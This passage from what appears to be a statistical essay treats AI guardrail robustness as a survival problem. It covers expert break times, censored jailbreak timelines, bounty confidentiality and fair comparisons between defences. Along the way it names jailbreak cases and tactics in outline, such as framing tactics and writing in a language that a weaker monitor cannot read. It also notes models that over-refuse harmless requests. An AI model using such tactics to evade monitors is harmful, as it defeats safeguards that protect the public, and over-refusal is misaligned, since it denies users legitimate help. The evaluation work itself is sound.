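The ratio between two timings is just as uncertain. If two guardrails are equally strong, the chance that one time is at least r times the other is 2 / (1 + r). Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, and equally strong guardrails would produce a gap at least that large 4.7% of the time (2/43). The 95% interval for the true ratio of the means runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39.

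| Contrast | Times | Observed ratio | Chance of such a gap if equally strong | 95% interval for the true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart | 10 minutes, 7 hours | 42 | 4.7% | 1.1 to 1,638 |
| Two subjects, same model | 10 minutes, 5 hours | 30 | 6.5% | 0.8 to 1,170 |
| Two companies, same subject | 30 minutes, 5 hours | 10 | 18% | 0.3 to 390 |

If each time in the table comes from a single test, only the first comparison rules out equal strength at the usual 95% confidence level, and only narrowly. The newer system could then be anywhere from barely better than the older one to more than a thousand times better.

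The choice of examples may also affect the comparison. The Institute has studied more than 30 systems and published this pair to illustrate progress. If ten equally strong guardrails were each broken once, with break times drawn from the same exponential distribution, the slowest would take at least 42 times as long as the fastest in about 48% of experiments. It would be unfair to assume that the Institute picked its two extremes, but readers can't rule out some selection without seeing the other times.

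### If expert times vary less

The exponential assumption may be too pessimistic. It implies that an expert who hasn't yet succeeded is as likely to do so in the first minute as in any minute of the seventh hour, but inventing a new technique takes time even when everything goes well. If success becomes more likely as the work goes on, break times cluster more tightly around their mean and a single timing is more informative. The Weibull curve can represent this with a shape k above 1.

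| Shape k | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Mean after one break at 7 hours | True ratio after an observed ratio of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 100% | 1.9 to 276 hours | 1.1 to 1,638 |
| 2 | 52% | 3.2 to 39 hours | 6.7 to 262 |
| 3 | 36% | 4.0 to 21 hours | 12 to 142 |

With k = 3, the newer system is stronger by a factor of at least 12. But two timings aren't enough to determine k, and break times could also vary more than an exponential distribution allows. That would happen if some testers were far more skilled than others, or if testers either found a good idea early or never found one.

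The Institute's two times probably don't vary equally. Anyone who knows a public attack can apply it in roughly 10 minutes, but finding a new one could take much more or less than seven hours. If we treat the 10 minutes as exact and the seven hours as a draw from an exponential distribution, the true ratio lies between 11 and about 1,660.

The attack methods are also evidence of progress, regardless of how long the attacks took. A public technique was enough to break the older system, while the testers had to invent one for the newer system. Assuming they tried the public attacks first, the newer guardrail would have stopped an attacker who could only copy published attacks. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the factor of 40 is a poor guide to its size.

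### What repeated trials would show

The simplest remedy is to have several experts attack the same version of a guardrail without sharing notes. One expert can't provide several break times, because after the first success they already know a jailbreak that works. If break times are exponentially distributed with an average of 7 hours, the intervals shrink as follows when more experts are added.

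| Separate breaks | Total expert hours | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.9 to 276 hours |
| 5 | 35 | 3.4 to 22 hours |
| 10 | 70 | 4.1 to 15 hours |
| 20 | 140 | 4.7 to 11 hours |

Most of the gain comes from the first few repeats. Five experts working a total of 35 hours reduce the upper limit from 276 hours to 22, and paying them is a modest expense for a company that uses hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours on automated attacks. If each guardrail were broken five times and the averages still differed 42-fold, the interval for the true ratio would be about 11 to 156.

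Repeats would also show how much the times vary. If five experts took 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 hours, the times would be so close together that the exponential assumption would look wrong, and an ordinary interval based on their spread would put the mean between 5 and 9 hours. If they took 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20 hours, the mean would again be 7, but the wide exponential interval would be about right. From the second result, the developer would also learn that a few attackers will succeed much sooner than the mean suggests.

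Both the guardrail and the testers' knowledge of it changed between rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, so the rounds were not repeats of this kind. OpenAI had used the same cycle in 2025 for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, in which the Institute attacked prototypes and the company strengthened them before the next attempt. This is a good way to find and repair weaknesses before launch. To also estimate how long a guardrail lasts, the company could keep one version unchanged and give it to several new testers, chosen at random if it wants to compare versions.

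### Capability and effort

The Institute found little sign that more capable models are harder to jailbreak, although they might be expected to be better at recognising a trick. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition that it ran with the security firm Gray Swan. Capability accounted for only 9.7% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies describes the trend as positive but small compared with the 40-fold difference in his team's timings.

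A weak correlation in a small sample doesn't prove that the true correlation is weak. With 20 models, for example, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.31 would run from about −0.15 to 0.66. The competition measured the share of attacks that succeeded, not the time an expert needed, so its result can't be compared directly with the timings.

The Institute says robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying its defences. The contrast between subjects is better evidence for this than the correlation. One model took five hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other subjects, though its general capability was the same in both tests. Companies had added monitoring for biology that didn't cover everything else. Effort may not be the whole reason, because the Institute also notes that subjects with few innocent uses are easier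 to guard without blocking legitimate work. It also gives no figure for effort, such as money or staff time, that could be plotted against break times.

OpenAI's models fit the explanation fairly well. The company tested how often the models, without their outer classifiers, refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Cybersecurity attacks refused | High-risk biology attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
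| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 97.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but hardly more robust. Robustness improved much more with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the gain to new training methods aimed at robustness. Even Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-6 family, refused far more attacks than the previous flagship.

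The comparison exaggerates the jump, because OpenAI generated the prompts with attacking models instructed to jailbreak its earlier models. To check that the new training worked more widely, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in the training. It also cautions that some of Luna's high scores may come from a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well as harmful ones.

Greater capability can even make a model easier to attack. The Institute gives the example of an attacker who talks to the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Robustness can also fall from one release to the next. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks decline in these two models, which it considers its most capable released models for cybersecurity. He says OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models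 refuse, but he describes the decline as only partly repaired.

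## What public jailbreak timelines can show

Timed expert tests cover only a few guardrails, but hackers, researchers and journalists publish jailbreak reports about many more. Anyone can look up when a model came out and when someone first claimed to have broken it. The time between those dates is an imperfect measure of how long the guardrails lasted, because it also depends on who was attacking, who checked the claim and who was free to talk about it.

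### Building the dataset

Each row of the dataset should describe one version of a guardrail on one model, since a new classifier starts a new lifetime. The row should include the dates of release, first claimed break, confirmation, patch and retirement, along with the definition of a break that the claim meets and who checked the claim.

Existing databases usually have one entry per technique. *Universal Prompt Disables Guardrails* (2025), an entry in the security company Promptfoo's database, covers a single jailbreak that researchers tried on 32 models. It gives separate dates for the research paper (1 August 2025) and the database entry (31 August 2025), and labels the evidence as reported by the paper. A timeline would need a row for each model, with its own test date. The paper's date wouldn't work for every row, because Anthropic released one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 29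 September 2025. Using the paper's date would give that model's guardrail a lifetime of minus 59 days. The researchers presumably added the model in a later version of the paper.

The table fills in four rows, turned on their side.

| | gpt-oss | Grok 4 | GPT-5.5, biology | Claude Fable 5, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 August 2025 | 9 July 2025 | Bounty opened 23 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
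| First claim | 6 August 2025 | Private by 6 April 2026, possibly by 15 July 2025 | Confidential | 11 June 2026 at the latest |
| Confirmation | Not reported | Bounty programme, by 6 April 2026 | Confidential | Anthropic, by 12 June 2026, as a narrow bypass |
| Patch | Impossible in downloaded copies | No longer a serious problem by 6 April 2026 | Confidential | New version on 1 July 2026 |
| Retirement | Impossible for downloaded copies | Not reported | Bounty testing ended 27 July 2026 | Withdrawn 12 June 2026 |
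| Event | Prohibited answers on several subjects | Low-severity jailbreak | One prompt that unlocks five biology questions | Help that the model had first refused |
| Evidence | The hacker's own post | Bounty programme's checks | None public | Reviews by Anthropic and an outside expert |

The first row comes from Dataconomy (2025), which reported that Pliny the Liberator had posted a jailbreak of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Pliny is the hacker who later claimed to have broken Fable 5. OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 contest for finding new risks in the gpt-oss models, but Pliny announced the jailbreak publicly instead of submitting it.

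News coverage of a claim should not raise its evidence grade unless the journalist checked the claim. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats Anthropic's own success rate for the new classifier, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation.

### When the break happened

A confirmed report gives the latest possible date of a break, which may have happened much earlier. The Grok 4 row comes from 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Patent Litigation Framing" Tactic*. The page gives 15 July 2025 as the disclosure date, six days after Grok 4's release, and 0DIN published the case 265 days later. It lists Grok 4 among 18 affected models but not when anyone tested each one. The guardrail may have failed within six days, or someone may have tried the technique on Grok 4 only later. The report establishes only that the guardrail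 failed within 271 days of release.

Public jailbreak timelines can show the interval in which a guardrail was first broken, but usually not the exact date. Statisticians call this interval censoring. The interval runs from the last date the guardrail was known to be intact to the first date it was known to be broken. For public jailbreaks, it usually has to start at release, because people rarely publish failed attempts. Treating the announcement date as the date of the break makes guardrails appear to last longer than they do.

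Liu, Smola and colleagues (2016), in *Attributing Hacks*, had the same problem with hacked websites. They knew when a site had appeared on a blacklist, but not when the attacker had got in. Skilled hackers often keep a technique to themselves while it still gives them plenty of targets, so the gap can be long. The team's method uses the probability of what someone actually observed:

- for a break between times a and b, S(a) − S(b);
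- for a guardrail still unbroken at time c, S(c).

Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole dataset. The best estimate is the survival curve that maximizes this likelihood.

Suppose researchers check ten guardrails once, 30 days after release, and find that four have broken. If S(30) is the probability that a guardrail lasts more than 30 days, the likelihood is (1 − S(30))^4 × S(30)^6, which is largest when S(30) is 0.6. If the hazard is constant, the estimated mean lifetime is −30 / ln(0.6), or about 59 days. Recording all four breaks on day 30 would raise the estimate to 75 days (300 days ÷ 4 breaks), while recording them on day 0 would lower it to 45 days (180 days ÷ 4 breaks).

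More frequent checks narrow the period in which a change could have happened. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, the software developer Willison describes a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute on the evening Anthropic withdrew the model. The script received an answer at 6:57:59 p.m. Pacific time and an error at 6:59:00, so Willison knew to within 61 seconds when he had lost access. Researchers could send a set of known jailbreaks to every major model each day, which would date patches, and any return of an old weakness, to within about a day. These checks wouldn't show when a technique the researchers didn't know about first succeeded.

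### Guardrails that enter the record late

A dataset can also leave some guardrails out completely. Suppose a new database includes every guardrail that is still unbroken on the day it opens. Guardrails that failed before that day never enter it, so the older ones it contains are all survivors. Statisticians call this left truncation. It differs from censoring, where a guardrail is in the data but its full lifetime is unknown. Ignoring the missing guardrails makes guardrails appear to last longer than they do.

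Suppose the database contains ten guardrails. Its maintainers followed four of them from release, and these broke on days 5, 20, 45 and 80. The other six were 30 days old when they entered the database, and broke on days 40, 50, 60, 70, 90 and 100. The uncorrected estimate counts all ten from release, while the corrected one counts each guardrail only from the day it entered the database.

| Day of break | Counted, uncorrected | S, uncorrected | Counted, corrected | S, corrected |
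|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.70 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 45 | 7 | 0.60 | 7 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.31 |

The correction uses the Kaplan-Meier formula with different counts. It leaves the six late entrants out of the counts for days 5 and 20, because they could not have appeared in the data if they had broken on those days. This lowers the estimated median lifetime from 50 days to 20.

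The start of the corrected curve is less precise because it depends on only four guardrails. If the maintainers had followed none from release, they could have estimated survival only for guardrails that had already lasted 30 days. Of the eight under observation after day 30, five (62.5%) lasted beyond day 50. The correction assumes that the late entrants are typical of guardrails that last 30 days. If the maintainers chose them because they were famous for holding up, the estimate would still be too high.

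Records of patches can have the opposite gap. Under its bounty terms, 0DIN publishes a weakness in a model only after deciding that it no longer seriously affects mainstream models. Jailbreaks that still work are therefore missing, and an average of the published cases leaves out the slowest patches. The case that includes Grok 4 took 265 days from disclosure to publication, and 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Anglo-Saxon Constraint" Tactic* took 204 days. These waits don't measure patch time alone, because a jailbreak can also stop mattering when companies replace the vulnerable models without repairing them.

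### False, missing and newsworthy reports

Other distortions depend on how people behave. The table shows how large they could be for a guardrail with a constant hazard and a true mean lifetime of 50 days.

| What happens | Apparent mean lifetime |
|---|---|
| Every break becomes public 20 days late | 70 days |
| The database includes only guardrails that have lasted 30 days, without correction | 80 days |
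| Only one in five successful attackers reports the break | 250 days |
| False claims are as frequent as real breaks | 25 days |
| The model draws ten times as much attack | 5 days |
| The press covers every break in the first week but only one in ten later breaks | 25 days |

The 250-day figure is based on the assumption that other attackers keep succeeding at the same rate until one of them reports it. The rate of false claims adds to the rate of real breaks, so the first claim of either kind arrives in half the time the first real break takes.

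False claims persist because few people check them. Schneier, a well-known security expert, did not examine the evidence when he repeated, in a two-sentence post, the claim that someone had bypassed Fable 5's restrictions within days. It is better to draw one curve for first claims and another for confirmed breaks, because counting only confirmed breaks would leave out real ones that nobody confirmed. A wide gap between the curves would show that the result depends heavily on which claims researchers believe.

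A famous model's guardrail fails sooner in calendar days, though not in attacker hours. Larger rewards have a similar effect. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for a universal biology jailbreak of GPT-5.5 to $50,000 with 18 days of testing left, so a break in those last days might have been due to the larger reward. 0DIN pays only for jailbreaks that affect the latest generation of models, so its hunters have little reason to keep attacking older ones. Reports about an older model may therefore stop even if its guardrail hasn't become harder to break.

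Faster jailbreaks also get more publicity. Pliny made headlines by breaking gpt-oss on launch day, but the same jailbreak 200 days later would probably have received much less attention. A dataset built from news articles will therefore overrepresent early breaks.

Many failures never become public because researchers have nowhere to report them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product feedback instead, but found no way to describe a technique and no promise of a response.

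In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of dangerous answers, and got only an automated reply. The public learned of this report in August 2026 because he wrote an article about it, which most people who get no answer probably don't do.

A missing reporting channel can make a guardrail look either stronger or weaker. Some researchers stay silent, but others post their jailbreaks on social media, where they enter the public record at once. If posting is more common, a company that ignores reports could have more public breaks than one that collects them privately.

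Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them by one standard and publish how often each model breaks and how long fixes take. Researchers from several American universities took a first step in July 2026 when they released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. Such a system would give every report a reliable date, though not every attacker would use it.

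### Breaks that stay confidential

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had an unusually clear definition of a break. A participant had to find one prompt that got answers to all five biology questions, starting from an empty chat and without triggering moderation. Only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, was in scope. With the number of participants and the hours they spent, the bounty could have provided a good survival time or a useful censored one.

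But participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The public record could therefore look the same whether someone found a universal jailbreak or everyone failed. This makes the lack of reports a missing result, not a censored observation with 95 days of survival.

The original bounty promised $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI was still offering a reward for GPT-5.5 when it raised the amount in July. This is weak evidence that nobody had won by then, because OpenAI could also have decided to pay for more than one jailbreak. That month it also turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, again with a non-disclosure agreement, so the public record will have the same gap for later models unless OpenAI publishes the results.

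Anthropic's rules on disclosing jailbreaks differ by subject. Participants in its bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons need permission to discuss them, even after they are repaired, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Its newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected companies. If both sets of guardrails broke equally often, the public record would make the weapons guardrails look stronger.

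Confidentiality can also hide breaks of other companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the bounty agreements don't clearly allow a participant to tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. One agreement might therefore keep several breaks out of the dataset. Some private findings come out later, as in Davies's talk about his team's work with OpenAI and Anthropic. These accounts usually appear when the developer and the testers are ready, so their dates are weak evidence of when the guardrail failed.

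In July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker announced a technique that supposedly worked on all major models but withheld it, though no agreement required secrecy. Outsiders can't tell from such an announcement alone whether the technique works, on which versions, or by what definition of a break. The dataset should list it as an unconfirmed claim and use it to date a model's break only if an independent tester confirms that it works on that model.

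Jailbreakers can prove that they had a technique by a certain date without revealing it then. They can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the prompt and some random text. Anyone who later receives both can recalculate the code and confirm that the prompt existed when the hash was published. The hash wouldn't prove that the prompt worked at the time, and later testing might not either, because the developer may have changed the model since. A trusted tester would have to try the prompt on the day the hash was published.

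### Upper limits and rankings

Public timelines are most reliable for upper limits. The first public claim against gpt-oss came within a day of release, whether or not the claim was true. The date of a confirmed break is also an upper limit on the guardrail's lifetime, under the definition of a break used to confirm it, because earlier secret breaks could only make the true lifetime shorter.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for the share of a group of guardrails that broke within a given time. If researchers list all 40 guardrail versions released in a year, and 12 have a confirmed break within 30 days, then at least 30% broke in that time. Unreported breaks can only raise that share, and guardrails that the developer withdrew early still count among the 40. The list has to come from release announcements, since a list compiled from jailbreak reports would leave out the guardrails that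 nobody reported breaking.

Public timelines don't give a similar upper limit on the share that broke, because the other 28 may have held, or their breaks may be secret, unconfirmed or under a non-disclosure agreement. Trends are also hard to interpret. If the first public claim takes longer in 2027 than in 2026, guardrails may have improved, or more of the best attackers may have joined private bounties.

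Rankings are even less reliable, partly because the same technique can break models released months apart. 0DIN's second case lists both Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025. If we count from each model's release to the disclosure date of 18 December 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lasted about ten months and Gemini 3 Flash less than three weeks. The same technique beat both, so the difference reflects only how old each model was.

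Ranking guardrails by headlines could also put a strong one near the bottom. Fable 5 became famous for breaking within days, but it held up in FAR.AI's test of four models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. FAR.AI published its results four weeks after Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, so they may not apply to the version that made the news. The four models can still be compared with each other because FAR.AI used the same attacks on each and defined a break the same way, as success on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

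## How to compare two defences fairly

A raw count of breaks can make the weaker of two guardrails look stronger. Suppose guardrail A has a hazard of 0.10 per hour against experts and 0.01 against novices, while guardrail B has a hazard of 0.20 against experts and 0.02 against novices. A's hazard is half of B's against both groups, but A is famous and attracts mostly experts, while B attracts mostly novices. Whenever an attacker succeeds, a new one of the same skill takes over.

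| | Expert hours | Novice hours | Breaks by experts | Breaks by novices | All breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail A | 900 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 91 |
| Guardrail B | 100 | 900 | 20 | 18 | 38 |

Both guardrails faced 1,000 hours of attack. A is half as easy to break as B, but the totals alone make it look 2.4 times as easy.

Attacker skill is a confounder because it affects the number of breaks and differs between guardrail A's attackers and guardrail B's. Testers can correct for it by stratifying, which means comparing the guardrails separately within each skill group. Experts broke A 90 times in 900 hours and B 20 times in 100 hours. Novices broke A once in 100 hours and B 18 times in 900 hours. In both groups, the ratio of A's break rate to B's is 0.5. To get a single figure for each guardrail, testers can apply its two rates to the same mix of attackers. With 500 hours from each group,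 A would have 55 breaks and B 110. A Cox model with a separate baseline hazard for each skill group would also estimate the ratio at 0.5.

Stratifying works only if both kinds of attacker tried both guardrails. If experts had attacked only A and novices only B, nobody could separate the strength of the guardrails from the skill of the attackers. Stratifying also corrects only for differences that the testers recorded. If the experts who attacked A were more skilled than those who attacked B, the ratio within the expert group would still be wrong. A planned experiment can avoid most of these problems.

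### Keeping the conditions equal

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreak studies often do something like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another, which no reasonable medical study would do. In one study, an attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%, but the first could pick the best of 392 answers to each request, while the second produced only one. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

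To compare two guardrails, testers should put the same model behind both, since the model's own refusals also stop attacks. They can't do this when comparing complete products, so the result applies to the products rather than to the guardrails alone. Both tests must also use the same definition of a break and the same requests, because a guardrail can be strong on biology and weak on other subjects.

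Testers also need the same access to both defences. A tester who sees a classifier's scores can use them to improve an attack after every attempt, while one who sees only refusals has to guess. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) points out that providers may tighten the filters on accounts that repeatedly break the rules. A tester who uses the same account to test both guardrails might therefore face a stricter version of the second.

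Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defences with fixed budgets. Attacks of the same type got the same number of queries, so an attack with many variants could repeat each one fewer times. As a baseline, they also used each budget to repeat the plain request. This baseline is useful because on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, attacks that gave the model a fixed persona did worse than the plain request.

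### Assigning attackers

Testers can balance skill by assigning attackers to guardrails at random. On average, this also balances unmeasured traits, such as patience or experience with a particular kind of classifier.

In a small study, random assignment can still divide skilled attackers unevenly. If 20 attackers include four experts and ten people go to each guardrail, there is a 9% chance that all four experts get the same one. Testers can prevent this by randomising within each skill group, so that two experts go to each guardrail. They could measure skill beforehand by timing how long each person takes to break the same older guardrail.

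Evaluators should report results separately for each group of attackers, because one guardrail may be better against novices and the other against experts. Anthropic has found that public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex weaknesses. A comparison that used only bounty participants could miss the complex weaknesses.

When experts are scarce, each one can attack both guardrails, which avoids the differences in skill that would arise between two separate groups. But attackers learn from the first guardrail. Suppose guardrails A and B are equally strong, and everyone needs 10 hours to break the first one they attack and 5 to break the second. If everyone starts with A, it appears to last twice as long as B. If half start with each, both average 7.5 hours.

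Balancing the order in which people attack two guardrails makes the comparison fair only if practice on each helps equally with the other. Suppose practice on A cuts the time needed to break B from 10 hours to 2, but practice on B cuts the time for A from 10 hours only to 8. Even with a balanced order, A averages 9 hours and B averages 6, although both last 10 hours against someone who has practised on neither. This could easily happen when B is an extension of A. Testers can check for it by comparing the times from each person's first attack only. If the result clearly differs from the one using all attacks, they should rely on the first attacks alone.

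### Judging and stopping

Judges should not know which guardrail produced an answer, since they might be more lenient towards the one they expect to win. Removing standard refusal messages and other identifying text helps hide which guardrail was used.

This doesn't help if the answers themselves mislead the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems. A judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each system puts the success rate at 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes for the first system, but 90% and 30% for the second. People therefore need to check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each guardrail separately, not just its overall accuracy.

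*Helpful to a Fault* includes a human check of this kind, using 260 samples that covered all seven languages in the study. When the automatic judge decided that an agent had completed a step of a harmful plan, people agreed 99% of the time, and the judge caught 94% of the completed steps. These are good results, but figures pooled across all samples could hide frequent errors in judging one model's answers.

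Testers also need to decide in advance how many hours each attacker gets and when the study ends. If they check the results five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, they will wrongly declare a winner about 14% of the time. Testers who plan several checks can use the stricter thresholds that statisticians have developed for such studies.

### Adapting the attacks

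A fixed collection of old jailbreaks favours the newer guardrail, because its developer may have trained it on them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They warn that their figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed between defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that prompt injection defences that did well against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones.

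Attackers should have the same time and resources to adapt to each guardrail. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a guardrail on AI agents this way. Its automated attacker used the same settings, number of samples and three rounds of refinement against the finished guardrail as against the unguarded agent. The attacker's success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on private data, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for the type of attack the guardrail handled worst.

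A fair comparison also needs varied attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited defences that check or change the user's input, and found that every defence against single-message attacks made at least one attack more successful. Results for single messages did not predict results for longer conversations on any of the six models. Testers should therefore include both single-message attacks and longer conversations, and use a statistical test that can detect whether a new guardrail is worse as well as whether it is better.

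### How many breaks are enough

The precision of a hazard ratio depends on the number of breaks rather than on the number of hours. If two guardrails face equal amounts of attack and have d breaks between them, the logarithm of the estimated ratio has a standard deviation of about 2/√d. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the true logarithm must be about 2.8 standard deviations from zero. This gives

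d = (2 × 2.8 / ln r)² ≈ 31.4 / (ln r)²,

where r is the true hazard ratio.

| True effect of the new guardrail | Breaks needed, both guardrails together |
|---|---|
| Hazard falls by a quarter (r = 0.75) | 380 |
| Hazard halves (r = 0.5) | 66 |
| Hazard falls to a quarter (r = 0.25) | 17 |

The formula is only approximate when breaks are few. With 17 breaks, an exact calculation gives a 76% chance of detecting the difference. The breaks should also come from different attackers, since variations of one jailbreak add little information.

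Developers have far fewer universal jailbreaks than these numbers require. Anthropic's bounty for its older classifier design produced four in 695,000 queries. To show that a new design has half the hazard, testers would need about 44 universal jailbreaks of the old design and 22 of the new one. At the old design's rate, this would take 7.6 million queries against each, or about nine times as many as in all four of the company's bounties. At the latest bounty's rate of 114 queries per hour, the testing would take 134,000 hours, or 67 years of full-time work for one person.

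### Partial breaks

Anthropic therefore compared its designs by high-risk vulnerabilities (success on at least six of the eight questions), which are more common but still few. If two designs were equally strong, the number of vulnerabilities found in each should be roughly proportional to the queries it received. The older design had 13 in 695,000 queries. For each newer design, the table shows how often chance alone would produce so few vulnerabilities if it were only as strong as the older one.

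| Newer design | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Chance of so few if no stronger than the older design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 25% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 11% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 15% |

None of these comparisons is convincing by itself. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which would happen by chance 4.5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that reading requests and answers together helps, though nobody planned the combined comparison in advance.

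The bounties also differed in ways that weren't due to chance. The older design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the production version protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic argues that the difference in models matters little, because earlier tests showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, moved rewards towards universal jailbreaks and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, which improved their submissions. These changes probably made the later tests harder to withstand, so the results may understate the improvement.

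The way Anthropic counted queries may have had the opposite effect. It counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier pushes more users above 5%, which adds to its query count and lowers its rate of vulnerabilities per query. A count that doesn't depend on the guardrail, such as all queries from people who submitted a report, would avoid this.

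Partial breaks are a good substitute for universal jailbreaks only if they predict them equally well for both guardrails. Suppose A often leaks six of the eight answers but never the last two, while B usually blocks everything but occasionally fails on all eight. A will have more partial breaks and B more universal jailbreaks. In Anthropic's tests, 4 of the older design's 13 vulnerabilities were universal, compared with 1 of 8 for the newer designs. That difference could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from these data whether partial breaks predict universal jailbreaks equally well for the older and newer designs.

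Jailbreaks also differ in how capable they leave the model. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. When Anthropic applied two disguises that attackers had used against the older classifiers, the model scored only 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Testers who measure this loss can tell whether a jailbreak gives attackers expert answers or much less reliable ones.

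### Automated attackers

Automated attackers can produce hundreds of breaks with little human effort. They can also start each test with no memory of the last one, so the order in which the defences are tested doesn't affect the results. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses sensible rules for such tests. It fixes the number of queries, counts distinct weaknesses found per unit of time, has experts check a sample for false positives, and measures how often each weakness can be reproduced in independent trials.

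But an automated attacker may rank guardrails differently from people. Nasr and colleagues note that skilled people routinely outperform existing automated attacks, and a guardrail that stops the attacks one program uses most could still be easy for a creative person to break. Before relying on a program, testers could run it on several guardrails that people have already broken and see whether it ranks them in the same order as people did. Automated attacks are better for finding large differences and choosing which guardrails deserve an expensive human test.

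### Equal false refusal rates

A guardrail can always last longer by refusing more. If it blocks a random share f of all requests, its hazard per request falls from h to (1 − f) × h. Blocking 90% of requests at random would therefore make it last ten times as long, without making it any better at recognising attacks.

*BioFirewall* (2026) shows that comparing defences only by how much harmful material they refuse can be misleading. The paper tested how well Claude models screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4%, but Sonnet 5 also refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences, compared with 6.6% for Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 refused a random third of the sequences it now accepts, it would refuse about as many harmless sequences as Sonnet 5 and about 84% of the toxins. Opus 4.8 is therefore at least as good at telling toxins from harmless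 sequences.

Testers can easily make two classifiers block the same share of harmless conversations, because a classifier gives each exchange a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Before the attacks start, testers can run the same harmless conversations through both classifiers and adjust the thresholds until the shares match. For some of its comparisons, Anthropic set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

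Two classifiers that refuse equally often on one kind of traffic may differ on another. Anthropic found that its probe, which reads the model's internal activity, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A biologist would therefore see more refusals from the probe, even if both defences had the same refusal rate on WildChat. A fair comparison should match refusal rates for the users the developer most wants to keep, or report the rate separately for each group.

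Measuring low refusal rates also takes many conversations. To distinguish a rate of 0.05% from 0.1% with 80% power, testers need about 47,000 harmless conversations for each guardrail if they use separate samples. The 250 harmless prompts that Luo and Han used can reveal only much larger differences.

### Showing the trade-offs

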